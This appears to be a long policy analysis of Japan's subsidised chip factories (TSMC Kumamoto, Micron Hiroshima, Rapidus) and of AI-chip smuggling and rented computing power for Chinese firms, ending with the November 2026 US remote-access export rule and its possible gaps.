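The gains to the region are easier to see. By November 2024, 86 companies had announced new sites or expansions in Kumamoto. Kikuyo, the town that hosts the factories, used the extra tax revenue to make school lunches free. Manufacturers' investment in Kyushu rose by 80.3% in fiscal 2023, against 13.2% nationwide. That year alone overstates the region's lead, because investment grew more slowly in Kyushu than nationwide the year before, and companies' plans showed the same for the year after. Over the three years, including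 those plans, investment rose by about 87% in Kyushu and 54% nationwide. Part of the extra growth came from food and vehicle companies.

METI also cites a local banking group's estimate that the prefecture's chip industry, including Sony, Mitsubishi Electric and others, will create 10,700 jobs between 2022 and 2031. Even if TSMC were responsible for all of them, the ¥1.2 trillion planned for its two factories would come to ¥113 million per job, or about $700,000.

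The factories also have some drawbacks for Kumamoto. The first pumped about 2.5 million tonnes of groundwater in 2025, and the two together may need 8 million a year, according to HeadTopics' *구마모토 JASM 공장 성공 요인과 지하수 분쟁, 향후 과제 분석*, which relays Korean press reports. The prefecture wants companies to return as much water to the ground as they draw. JASM still uses Taiwanese equipment and materials, so Japanese suppliers have gained less than one might expect from the number of new sites.

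On 28 July 2026 a magnitude 7 earthquake struck Kumamoto. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC* that utilities at TSMC's factory there were back to normal a day later and that construction next door had resumed. Production restarted after six days, according to HeadTopics. Kumamoto is a safer site for customers worried about a war over Taiwan, but earthquakes interrupt production there as they do at TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

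### Micron in Hiroshima

Micron acquired the Hiroshima factory in 2013, when it bought the bankrupt Japanese memory maker Elpida. METI has approved three subsidies there, each for about a third of the cost:

- **¥46 billion for the 1β generation of DRAM**, which Micron began shipping under the plan in mid-2023.
- **¥167 billion for the 1γ generation**, made with EUV machines, with first shipments planned for the winter of 2025–26.
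- **¥500 billion for the generation after that**, approved in September 2025, with shipments planned for mid-2028.

Each project covers 40,000 wafers a month. The first project cost about ¥3.5 million per wafer of monthly capacity, compared with ¥21 million at Kumamoto 1, so Micron was probably upgrading existing lines. The latest costs ¥37.5 million per wafer of monthly capacity, which looks more like the cost of a new factory.

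Hiroshima is the only one of these sites likely to be supplying memory for AI chips already. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, and Micron builds one recent type, HBM3E, from its 1β generation of DRAM. Micron also makes DRAM in Taiwan, so it is uncertain how much of its HBM uses chips from Hiroshima. METI describes the 2028 product only as "next-generation" DRAM, but the newspaper Nikkei reported in November 2025 that the expansion would make HBM.

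Japan gains a secure place in a supply chain that has only three important HBM makers. The profits go to an American company, which has received both Japanese subsidies and more than $6 billion in CHIPS Act grants for factories in the United States.

### Rapidus and the IBM technology

Rapidus is much riskier. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded it in August 2022 with only ¥7.3 billion, according to Xataka's *Rapidus necesita convencer a los clientes de TSMC*. At the time, no factory in Japan made logic chips finer than about 40 nanometres. Rapidus planned to go straight to 2 nanometres, which only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were close to making.

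Rapidus got its technology from IBM, which had shown a 2-nanometre test chip in 2021 but needed a manufacturer because it had sold its chip factories years earlier. The two companies signed an agreement in December 2022, and Rapidus then sent about 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to learn the process. They began returning to Hokkaido in November 2024 to set up machines, including EUV lithography systems from ASML.

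The process uses *gate-all-around* transistors. A transistor's gate switches the current in a channel on and off. In this design the gate surrounds the channel, which reduces leakage when the transistor is very small. In July 2025 Rapidus announced that it had made working transistors of this type in Hokkaido.

Rapidus wants to process wafers one at a time through steps that other factories carry out in batches, so that customers receive their chips sooner. It does not plan to match TSMC's volume. Its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, says the market is moving toward this model, although no customer has yet tested it with a commercial order.

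### State money and state control at Rapidus

The state has funded Rapidus's research and development and bought ¥250 billion of its shares. In April 2026 METI approved another ¥631.5 billion for research and development, which raised that total to ¥2.354 trillion, according to Arab News' *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). The Nation's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* (2026) gives a total of ¥2.454 trillion for April, apparently because it includes the first ¥100 billion of share purchases.

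Private investors have contributed far less than the state. In February 2026, 32 companies put in ¥167.6 billion, more than the ¥130 billion that Rapidus had sought. With the founders' money and the state's shares, this brought Rapidus's capital to ¥424.95 billion (Evertiq, *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round*, 2026). Including research money, the state has supplied ¥2.6 trillion and private investors ¥175 billion, or about 6% of the total.

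Rapidus needs much more private money. Its plan through fiscal 2031 aims for about ¥1 trillion from private shareholders and more than ¥2 trillion in private loans, with the help of government guarantees, according to METI's *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026). Because of those guarantees, taxpayers could lose more than they have already paid if Rapidus failed. METI has also asked for another ¥150 billion to buy shares in fiscal 2027 and is considering ¥300 billion more for research, according to Adnkronos' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* (2026).

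The state deliberately took few votes. Its first ¥100 billion of shares carried 11.5% of them, and it also holds shares without votes. Rapidus's finance chief said that private shareholders would keep more than 80% of the votes in normal times, even when the state owned about 60% of the capital. Two provisions protect the state's interest:

- **A golden share** lets the state veto important decisions that would threaten economic security or its semiconductor policy.
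- **An emergency conversion** turns its non-voting shares into voting ones and gives it more than two-thirds of the votes, enough under Japanese law to approve a merger or rewrite the company's articles.

The state can use the emergency power only if Rapidus is likely to become insolvent, if its leading managers cannot work for a long period, or if it has committed fraud or seriously broken the law or its contracts. Officials must first consult the company and fail to find a remedy. The arrangement leaves commercial decisions to managers, but it also lets private shareholders control a company that the state has largely paid for.

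### The 2027 goal and the problem of yield

Rapidus plans to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the company had missed a deadline that summer to produce working SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. It was also struggling with dust and particles in its cleanroom.

Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* explains why trouble with SRAM matters. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit and needs six transistors and the wiring between them, and a processor can contain hundreds of millions of cells. Because the cells are identical and densely packed, they reveal defects that tests of single transistors miss. The report left it unclear whether Rapidus's individual cells failed or only larger blocks of them. A problem limited to the larger blocks would be easier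 to fix.

METI had been more positive in the spring, when its outside reviewers found enough progress to justify the extra ¥631.5 billion, according to its *第９回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026). The two accounts are compatible because the deadline for working SRAM fell after the review. Rapidus told Bloomberg it was still working toward its production date and would not discuss technical details, according to 聯合新聞網's *日本晶片國家隊前路坎坷 Rapidus 2奈米技術卡關…上市恐延宕*.

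Defects do the most damage to large chips. A common approximation gives the yield, the share of chips that work, as:

Yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the chip's area in square centimetres, and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. At a mature factory with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of 1-square-centimetre chips would work, but only 45% of 8-square-centimetre chips, which are about the size of an H100. At a new factory with 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of the small chips would work but only 2% of the large ones. A factory with Rapidus's problems might therefore sell small chips for years before it could make large AI processors profitably.

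On 3 December 2026 Rapidus announced that it would postpone some of its chips to the year ending March 2029 or later. 聯合新聞網's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*, relaying Nikkei, reports that standard chips for cars and robots will come first and high-performance AI chips later. Each type needs its own *process design kit*, the set of rules and models that engineers use to design a chip for a particular factory. Customers should receive the standard kit in early 2027 and the AI version around 2028.

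Rapidus blamed the delay on AI customers' rising requirements, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*, while Nikkei described a bottleneck in development. The delayed chips are the ones that most closely fit the American aim of an allied AI supply chain. Nikkei expected only small volumes of standard chips at first, which threatens Rapidus's goals of positive operating cash flow in fiscal 2029 and a stock-market listing in fiscal 2031.

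### Who will buy from Rapidus

By April 2026, Rapidus had spoken with more than 60 potential customers, most of them foreign, and about 10 had reached the stage of rough cost estimates, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). James (2026) reported in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* that in July the company still had no customer committed to buying in volume. In October it announced 17 partners, including the American software company Synopsys, that will help customers design chips but have not promised to buy any themselves.

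Rapidus's most likely early customers also depend on subsidies. METI will give Fujitsu and IBM's Japanese subsidiary up to ¥76 billion to develop energy-efficient AI chips, which both are expected to have Rapidus make, according to GMT8 Press' *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (2026). But Fujitsu is already buying 2-nanometre processors made by TSMC, which the American company Broadcom began shipping in February 2026 for Fujitsu's next server.

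The case for demand for Rapidus's chips rests on TSMC's full order book. Press reports that METI collected suggest that customers had booked all of TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity for 2026. The analyst Akira Minamikawa estimates that about 20% of the market will remain outside TSMC's reach, much of it companies with small orders, according to Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026). But TSMC reportedly plans three more 2-nanometre factories in Taiwan, and Samsung may more than double the planned output of its Texas plant, so the shortage may have eased by the time Rapidus can make large AI chips.

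Switching to Rapidus is also risky for the buyer. One executive told Reuters that his company could not move everything to Rapidus because it could not return to TSMC if the move failed. A customer can reduce that risk by ordering one minor product from Rapidus, but orders of that size would not fill a factory.

### Who paid

The Japanese state has committed more than half the money for these factories, mostly because of Rapidus. The table below compares the state's share with the companies'. It uses METI's planned costs and converts TSMC's dollar figures at the exchange rates when METI approved each project.

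| Project | State money, ¥ billion | Company money, ¥ billion | State share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto 1 | 476 | 680 | 41% |
| Kumamoto 2, original plan | 732 | 1,100 | 40% |
| Hiroshima, three projects | 713 | 1,430 | 33% |
| Rapidus, so far | 2,604 | 175 | 94% |
| Total | 4,525 | 3,385 | 57% |

Excluding Rapidus, companies pay more than 60%. The totals leave out running costs, and the Kumamoto 2 row will change under the plant's new plan.

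All of the state money is Japanese. The subsidies for Kumamoto and Hiroshima come from a ¥2.17 trillion fund run by the state research agency NEDO. Under the process described in NEDO's *特定半導体基金事業*, METI approves a company's plan, the company reports its spending, and NEDO reimburses up to half. In return, companies must keep producing for at least ten years. The fund also supports the storage-chip maker Kioxia, and the seven approved projects could use all but about ¥6 billion of it. Any extra support for Kumamoto 2 would therefore need new money.

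Under a wider framework in place since late 2024, Japan has also promised more than ¥10 trillion of public support for AI and chips by fiscal 2030. About ¥6 trillion of this is for subsidies and research contracts, and the rest is for share purchases, loans and guarantees. The government had allotted ¥3.3 trillion by its fiscal 2026 budget. The money comes from new bonds, an energy account, the government's investment account and cuts to older funds.

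The U.S. government contributed no money to these factories. Its 2022 agreement with Japan on chip cooperation had no budget, and IBM, a private company, supplied its own technology.

### Why the factories came to Japan

The order of events suggests that Japan's own strategy was the main cause of the first Kumamoto factory. METI published a semiconductor strategy in June 2021. TSMC announced the factory that November, and the subsidy law took effect on 1 March 2022, two months before the agreement with Washington and seven months before the American chip controls. *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略* (2026), by the electronics industry association JEITA, says people mocked earlier chip policies as slow, small and unrealistic. It credits the new policy's speed and funding, and describes the policy as an effort by Japanese government, industry, finance and universities with foreign partners.

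Japan's share of the world chip market fell from about 50% in the 1980s to under 10%. METI blames several causes, including the 1980s trade disputes in which Washington pressed Japan to limit its chip exports. It also blames Japanese companies' insistence on doing everything themselves, which helps explain why the new strategy relies on TSMC and IBM. Takaichi told parliament in February 2026 that semiconductors were central to her growth investment, according to METI's *経済産業省における半導体政策の動向について* (2026).

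American encouragement mattered most for Rapidus. The second of three steps in METI's strategy is to learn next-generation chipmaking through joint projects with the United States. No Japanese company had the technology, and IBM, which had no factories of its own, was the obvious partner. The American government could have blocked the technology transfer but supported it. Micron's case is more mixed because it had owned the Hiroshima plant for nearly a decade before the first subsidy.

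Fear of a crisis over Taiwan gave Japanese officials a reason to pay for factories that companies would not have built on their own, including TSMC's in Kumamoto and Rapidus's. The Kumamoto plant provides weaker protection against such a crisis because TSMC does its research and most of its packaging in Taiwan, and it needed Taipei's approval to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan. Rapidus would be less dependent on Taiwan, if it can make chips in volume.

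The weak yen probably played a smaller part than it first appears to. A dollar bought about ¥114 when TSMC announced its first factory and ¥150 by early 2024, when METI approved aid for the second. If buildings and labour paid for in yen account for 30% of a factory's cost, and imported machines for most of the rest, the yen's fall cuts the yen-priced part by 24% in dollars but the whole cost by only about 7%. The weaker yen also reduced the dollar value of TSMC's ¥476 billion subsidy and made Rapidus's imported machines more expensive.

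Customer demand shaped what the factories make. Sony, Denso and Toyota needed a nearby supply of older chips and invested in JASM, and in August 2026 Sony and TSMC agreed to set up another company in Kumamoto to make image sensors from 2029. AI demand led TSMC to change its plan for the second factory. But demand alone would not have kept these projects in Japan, since TSMC's 3-nanometre production there is still conditional on government support.

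American controls on China do not appear to have caused any of these projects. The controls' clearest benefits to Japan were Tokyo Electron's higher sales to China and Chinese companies' demand for rented computing power in Japanese data centres.

### Chinese retaliation

Since Tokyo joined the equipment controls, the Chinese government has restricted several kinds of trade that matter to Japan. Only some of the measures single out Japan.

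| Date | Chinese measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium, for all countries | National security |
| 6 January 2026 | Ban on exports of dual-use goods to Japan's armed forces and to any buyer that would help strengthen them | Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan |
| 7 January 2026 | Anti-dumping investigation of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used in chipmaking | Complaint by Chinese industry about low prices |
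| 24 February 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports to 20 named Japanese organisations and stricter checks on 20 others | Japan's "remilitarisation" |

Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, include some rare earths. China's 2026 measures followed Takaichi's statement to parliament on 7 November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal condition for using its armed forces. China's commerce ministry said that the January ban would not affect civilian trade, but a company that sells materials to both chipmakers and defence firms cannot be sure how officials will classify it.

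The gallium rule followed Japan's chip policy more closely, taking effect nine days after Japan's equipment controls. It was also a response to American and Dutch controls, so the harm to Japan cannot be attributed entirely to Japan's own policy. Whereas the export bans restrict what China sells, the dichlorosilane case could make a Japanese product more expensive in China. It affects an industry in which Japan is strong, but it would also raise costs for Chinese chipmakers.

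In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that senior Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that Beijing might cut off minerals needed for cars. Japan's controls on servicing remain looser than America's. The threats may have contributed to this, but Japan also had reason to protect Tokyo Electron's profits.

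China did not cite chip controls as the reason for any of its three measures in 2026, so it would be wrong to attribute all the harm they caused to Japan's part in the American strategy. Japan's position on Taiwan would have angered Beijing even if Tokyo Electron had sold its machines to China without limits.

### Exposure to American demands

Working with Washington has also made Japan more vulnerable to U.S. pressure, through tariffs and the MATCH Act's deadline for allies. Japan's $550 billion investment pledge (about ¥88 trillion), mostly loans and guarantees, is almost nine times the size of its domestic framework for AI and chips.

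The two governments also compete for the same companies. TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona, compared with more than $23 billion in its Japanese venture. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC would delay its second Japanese factory, partly because it was moving faster in the United States ahead of possible tariffs. The start date has since slipped by about a year, at least partly because of the change to 3-nanometre production. Tariffs may account for the rest of the delay.

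### The balance for Japan

The government mainly measures success by the sales of companies that make chips in Japan, which it wants to raise from ¥5 trillion in 2020 to ¥15 trillion in 2030 and ¥40 trillion in 2040. But the world market was about ¥50 trillion in 2020, and METI expects it to exceed ¥140 trillion in 2030, so tripling sales would leave Japan's share at roughly a tenth, about the same as in 2020. The weak yen also makes the target easier to reach. If companies had sold the same dollar amount of chips in 2026 as in 2020, their sales would have risen from ¥5 trillion to about ¥7.5 trillion, a quarter of the increase planned for 2030.

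Japan's measurable gains are 45,000 wafers a month of older chips, a larger supply of advanced memory and a surge of investment in Kyushu. The amount it paid can also be measured. Japan cannot know how many of the new suppliers would have invested anyway, or how much Beijing's informal pressure has harmed it, since companies rarely publicise the licences they fail to get. For AI chips, Japan has so far gained a supply of memory and two plans for processors, neither of which will produce much before 2028.

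Much of the case for spending ¥4.5 trillion is that it would help protect Japan in a Taiwan crisis, but the value of that protection depends on guesses. Suppose losing Taiwanese chips would cost Japan ¥30 trillion, and the new factories would prevent a fifth of that loss. If the yearly chance of a crisis were 2%, the expected saving over ten years would be about ¥1.1 trillion. At 8%, it would be about ¥3.4 trillion. Both estimates would be lower if chipmaking in Kumamoto could not continue for long without TSMC's engineers and suppliers in Taiwan, and higher if Rapidus learned to make AI chips that Japan could not buy anywhere else.

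## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Japan's new factories will make few AI chips before 2028, but Japanese data centres already rent out American ones, including to Chinese companies. Chinese companies use chips they may not buy in two ways, by renting them and by smuggling, which means shipping them to China without the licence that American law requires. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Both figures come from models, because smugglers hide their trade and cloud companies keep their customer lists private.

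### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (the median estimate) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's total AI computing power and a third of the AI computing power then in China. The estimate combines a calculation of chips leaving the legal supply chain with one of chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree.

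Epoch AI added up the cases of chips diverted from the supply chain that prosecutors and journalists had made public in 2024 and 2025. They come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power. In the larger one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia had found in Megaspeed's data centres. Some of these chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment alleges that most of the front company's orders went to China, but it gives a value only for the servers that arrived in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million.

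Epoch AI then lowers the total for false or exaggerated allegations and raises it for smuggling that nobody has detected. A rough version of the sum runs as follows:

1. Count three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others. That makes about 190,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Assume that 80% of this is accurate, which leaves about 150,000.
3. Assume that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling. The true total is then 150,000 ÷ 0.25, or 600,000.

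Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The rough sum gives 1.5 million if the detection rate is 10% and about 190,000 if it is 80%. Those results nearly match the ends of Epoch AI's range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the uncertainty comes mostly from the detection rate. No direct evidence on chips supports the 25% rate, which Epoch AI chose by analogy with tax evasion, where the rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because one arrest can expose a series of earlier shipments.

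Epoch AI estimated the number of chips on sale in China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Newspapers had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. The model allows for 38 to 150, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips that year. Near the middle of those ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, which raises the 2024 total to about 146,000. Volumes were larger in 2025, and the median estimate for both years combined is 700,000 H100-equivalents. This method can miss buyers who arrange their own imports, and it can count a chip twice if two sellers advertise the same stock.

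Averaging the two calculations gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is narrower than either has alone. The real uncertainty is probably wider, because the averaging assumes that their errors are unrelated, while several cases appear in both and both rely heavily on the same newspapers.

### Earlier estimates and trade records

Epoch AI took its method for counting sellers partly from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) models shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and cloud companies that buy large batches and re-export part of them. Its median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers'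 claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though sellers have reason to exaggerate.

The newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI reran the CNAS model, got slightly different numbers, and compares the estimates as follows.

| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
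| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1,289,000 |

For each year, Epoch AI counts between a quarter and a third more chips than the other estimate, but over 50% more computing power, because it assumes that smugglers handled newer models. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, since ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on CNAS's work. The Supermicro indictment alone also raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

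Trade records are firmer evidence of smuggling but point to far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held about 450 chips, roughly a thousandth of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025. Customs data reveal only shipments whose paperwork identifies the chip, which smugglers have good reason to avoid, so the records confirm that the routes exist but can't establish how many chips pass through them.

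Even with an exact count of smuggled chips, we would not know how useful they are. Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. For a long time, smugglers were unlikely to be caught. CNAS estimated that they made about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all of its export controls.

### Why renting was legal

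A Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia sends its data and programs over the internet and gets the results back, without ever receiving the chip. Export rules cover goods, software and technology, and BIS had advised companies that selling computing capacity was a service outside those rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

ByteDance could not buy restricted chips for a site of its own in Malaysia, because the October 2023 rule also applies to Chinese companies' sites abroad, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates. But a Malaysian or American company could buy the chips and rent them to ByteDance.

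The 2023 rule also covered chips going to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether renting counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now says it did and that renting to Chinese companies has therefore been illegal since 2023. Cloud companies have grounds to contest this interpretation, because BIS did not stop them from renting to Chinese customers for three years and its published advice suggested that renting was allowed.

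The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, suggests that American officials may have left renting alone on purpose. Renting let them see what Chinese companies were doing, preserved business for American cloud companies, and allowed them to threaten to cut off access later, which they could not do with chips already in China.

On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over cloud services, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Industry groups and foreign governments objected to giving Washington such broad power over a service that crosses borders, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The bill had still not become law when BIS acted.

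### Where the chips are and who rents them

Most of the known sites are in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips while the controls were in place. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the largest uncertainty about rented capacity is a cluster that the American company Oracle built for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in the region. INF Tech, a smaller Chinese company, rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Introl.

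Japan hosts Chinese customers too. Introl mentions a Tencent deal worth $1.2 billion, and the Financial Times has reported that Tencent uses Blackwell chips owned by Datasection, a Japanese company with a data centre in Osaka. Japan's government restricts exports of the machines China needs to make such chips, but American rules allowed a Japanese company to rent the finished chips to a Chinese company.

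Chinese laboratories do not publicise which chips they train on. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had trained recent models on Blackwell chips, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). The United States has never approved Blackwell sales to China, so if DePue is right, the laboratories rented the chips or used smuggled ones.

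### How much of China's supply is foreign

Estimates of China's total compute differ by more than a factor of two, partly because they refer to different dates.

| Estimate | Total, million H100-equivalents | Rented | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 | 1.03 million (36%) | 0.45 million (16%) |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 | 1 million (22%) | About 0.9 million (a fifth) |
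| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 | 1.2 million (a fifth) | Not separately stated |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for 2027 | 8.8 | 2.8 million (32%) | Not separately stated |

The Institute for Progress totals come from ServerNews, a Russian technology site that relays reporting from the South China Morning Post. The institute expects American designs to provide about 65% of China's computing power in 2027. The 6 million total is inferred from the rented amount and its share, both given in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

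The three estimates for 2026 nearly agree on the rented amount, at 1 million to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The rented share fell from 36% to about 20% because the totals grew while the rented amount changed little. The April estimate also included 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips and 460,000 of legal imports. Those two figures come largely from company sales data and are the most reliable parts of the estimate.

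A companion article in ChinaTalk reached the same total of 2.8 million by estimating demand. It estimated that China's AI services and training needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that this was 20% of all the chips China had. The article allows for a share of 10% to 30%, which would put the total anywhere from 1.9 million to 5.6 million, so the match with the supply-side figure may be a coincidence.

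Industry figures are harder to compare. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast of 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026 by the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur. An exaflop is a million trillion operations a second. The article does not give the number format, but the forecast equals about 2.6 million H100s if these are 16-bit operations and 1.3 million if they are 8-bit.

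Rented chips matter more for training large models than their share of the total implies. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the computing power available to China that is good enough for the most advanced models, because they are newer and grouped in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. Distance from China hardly slows training in foreign data centres, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside one building. In April ChinaTalk had thought that distance made these data centres unsuitable for large training runs. China's limits on sending personal data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than distance.

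### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, the Singapore company in Epoch AI's count, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia's inspections found about 86,000 of them. The rest might have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of those may have gone to China. C4ADS found that the company's complex ownership may lead back to China but did not establish that it does. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew criticism because his department had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

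In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American intelligence reportedly believes to be a Chinese spy, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which cites the New York Times. Singh describes her as a former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned, and days later BIS published a rule on rented computing power that had been delayed for months. ChinaTalk reports that Trump then pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. The allegations of spying and chip diversion were still unresolved in late November.

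BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the rule into effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the site will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes. A company's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese.

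Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that a significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, the measure that BIS uses to score single chips. An H100 scores 15,824:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758 H100s

Blackwell chips are about 2.5 times as powerful as H100s, so about 300 of them reach the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia are more than seven times the limit. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for research or a modest online service, but not for training a leading model. At half their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than eight years for a training run of 10^26 operations.

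The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, such as sites that share work over a network, so that a company cannot avoid it by splitting up a large cluster. It also covers access through an intermediary. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that includes customers who use the chips to train or provide models for a Chinese company. BIS will review applications case by case, and ChinaTalk reports that the agency expects about a hundred more a year.

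Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not say, the rule presumes that the supplier knew a licence was necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may also need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not let them ask. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

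If a data centre later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if the chips have already left the United States. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face "future export restrictions". Legal 500 notes that the rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applied in time but is still waiting for an answer.

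Advanced chips for five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need a licence whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. The Commerce Department can add other countries. It may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or a lower status under the export rules.

Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from the five-country licence requirement if the exporter files the required monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore send chips to its own data centre in Johor without that licence, although the limit on Chinese customers still applies there. The other exemption covers *commercial recommender systems*, the software that chooses which products or videos a user sees, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

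The five-country rule hinders some of Japan's rivals, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done. A non-American cloud company now needs a licence to bring chips to Johor but not to Osaka. But the limit on Chinese customers also restricts Japanese hosts, and a deal as large as the one reported for Tencent would almost certainly exceed it.

The same rule tightens checks on chips that foreign factories make for outside designers. Factories and packaging companies could previously clear some advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence by certifying that the chips fell below the limits. ChinaTalk says the rule ends this practice, and the new restrictions also cover designers in the five added countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the change as narrowing the available options.

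### Where the rule may leak

The widest gap in the controls is inside the United States, where selling chips to a data centre does not count as an export. A Chinese company can therefore still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this, but the Carnegie Endowment points out that BIS has few tools for controlling who uses an American data centre. Congress could give it another by passing a law on cloud services.

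A Chinese company could also stay under the limit by signing many small contracts. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, none of them would need a licence. In this respect the rule restricts training more than inference, because the company could run finished models for its users on these chips but could not easily train one large model across sites that exchange data too slowly.

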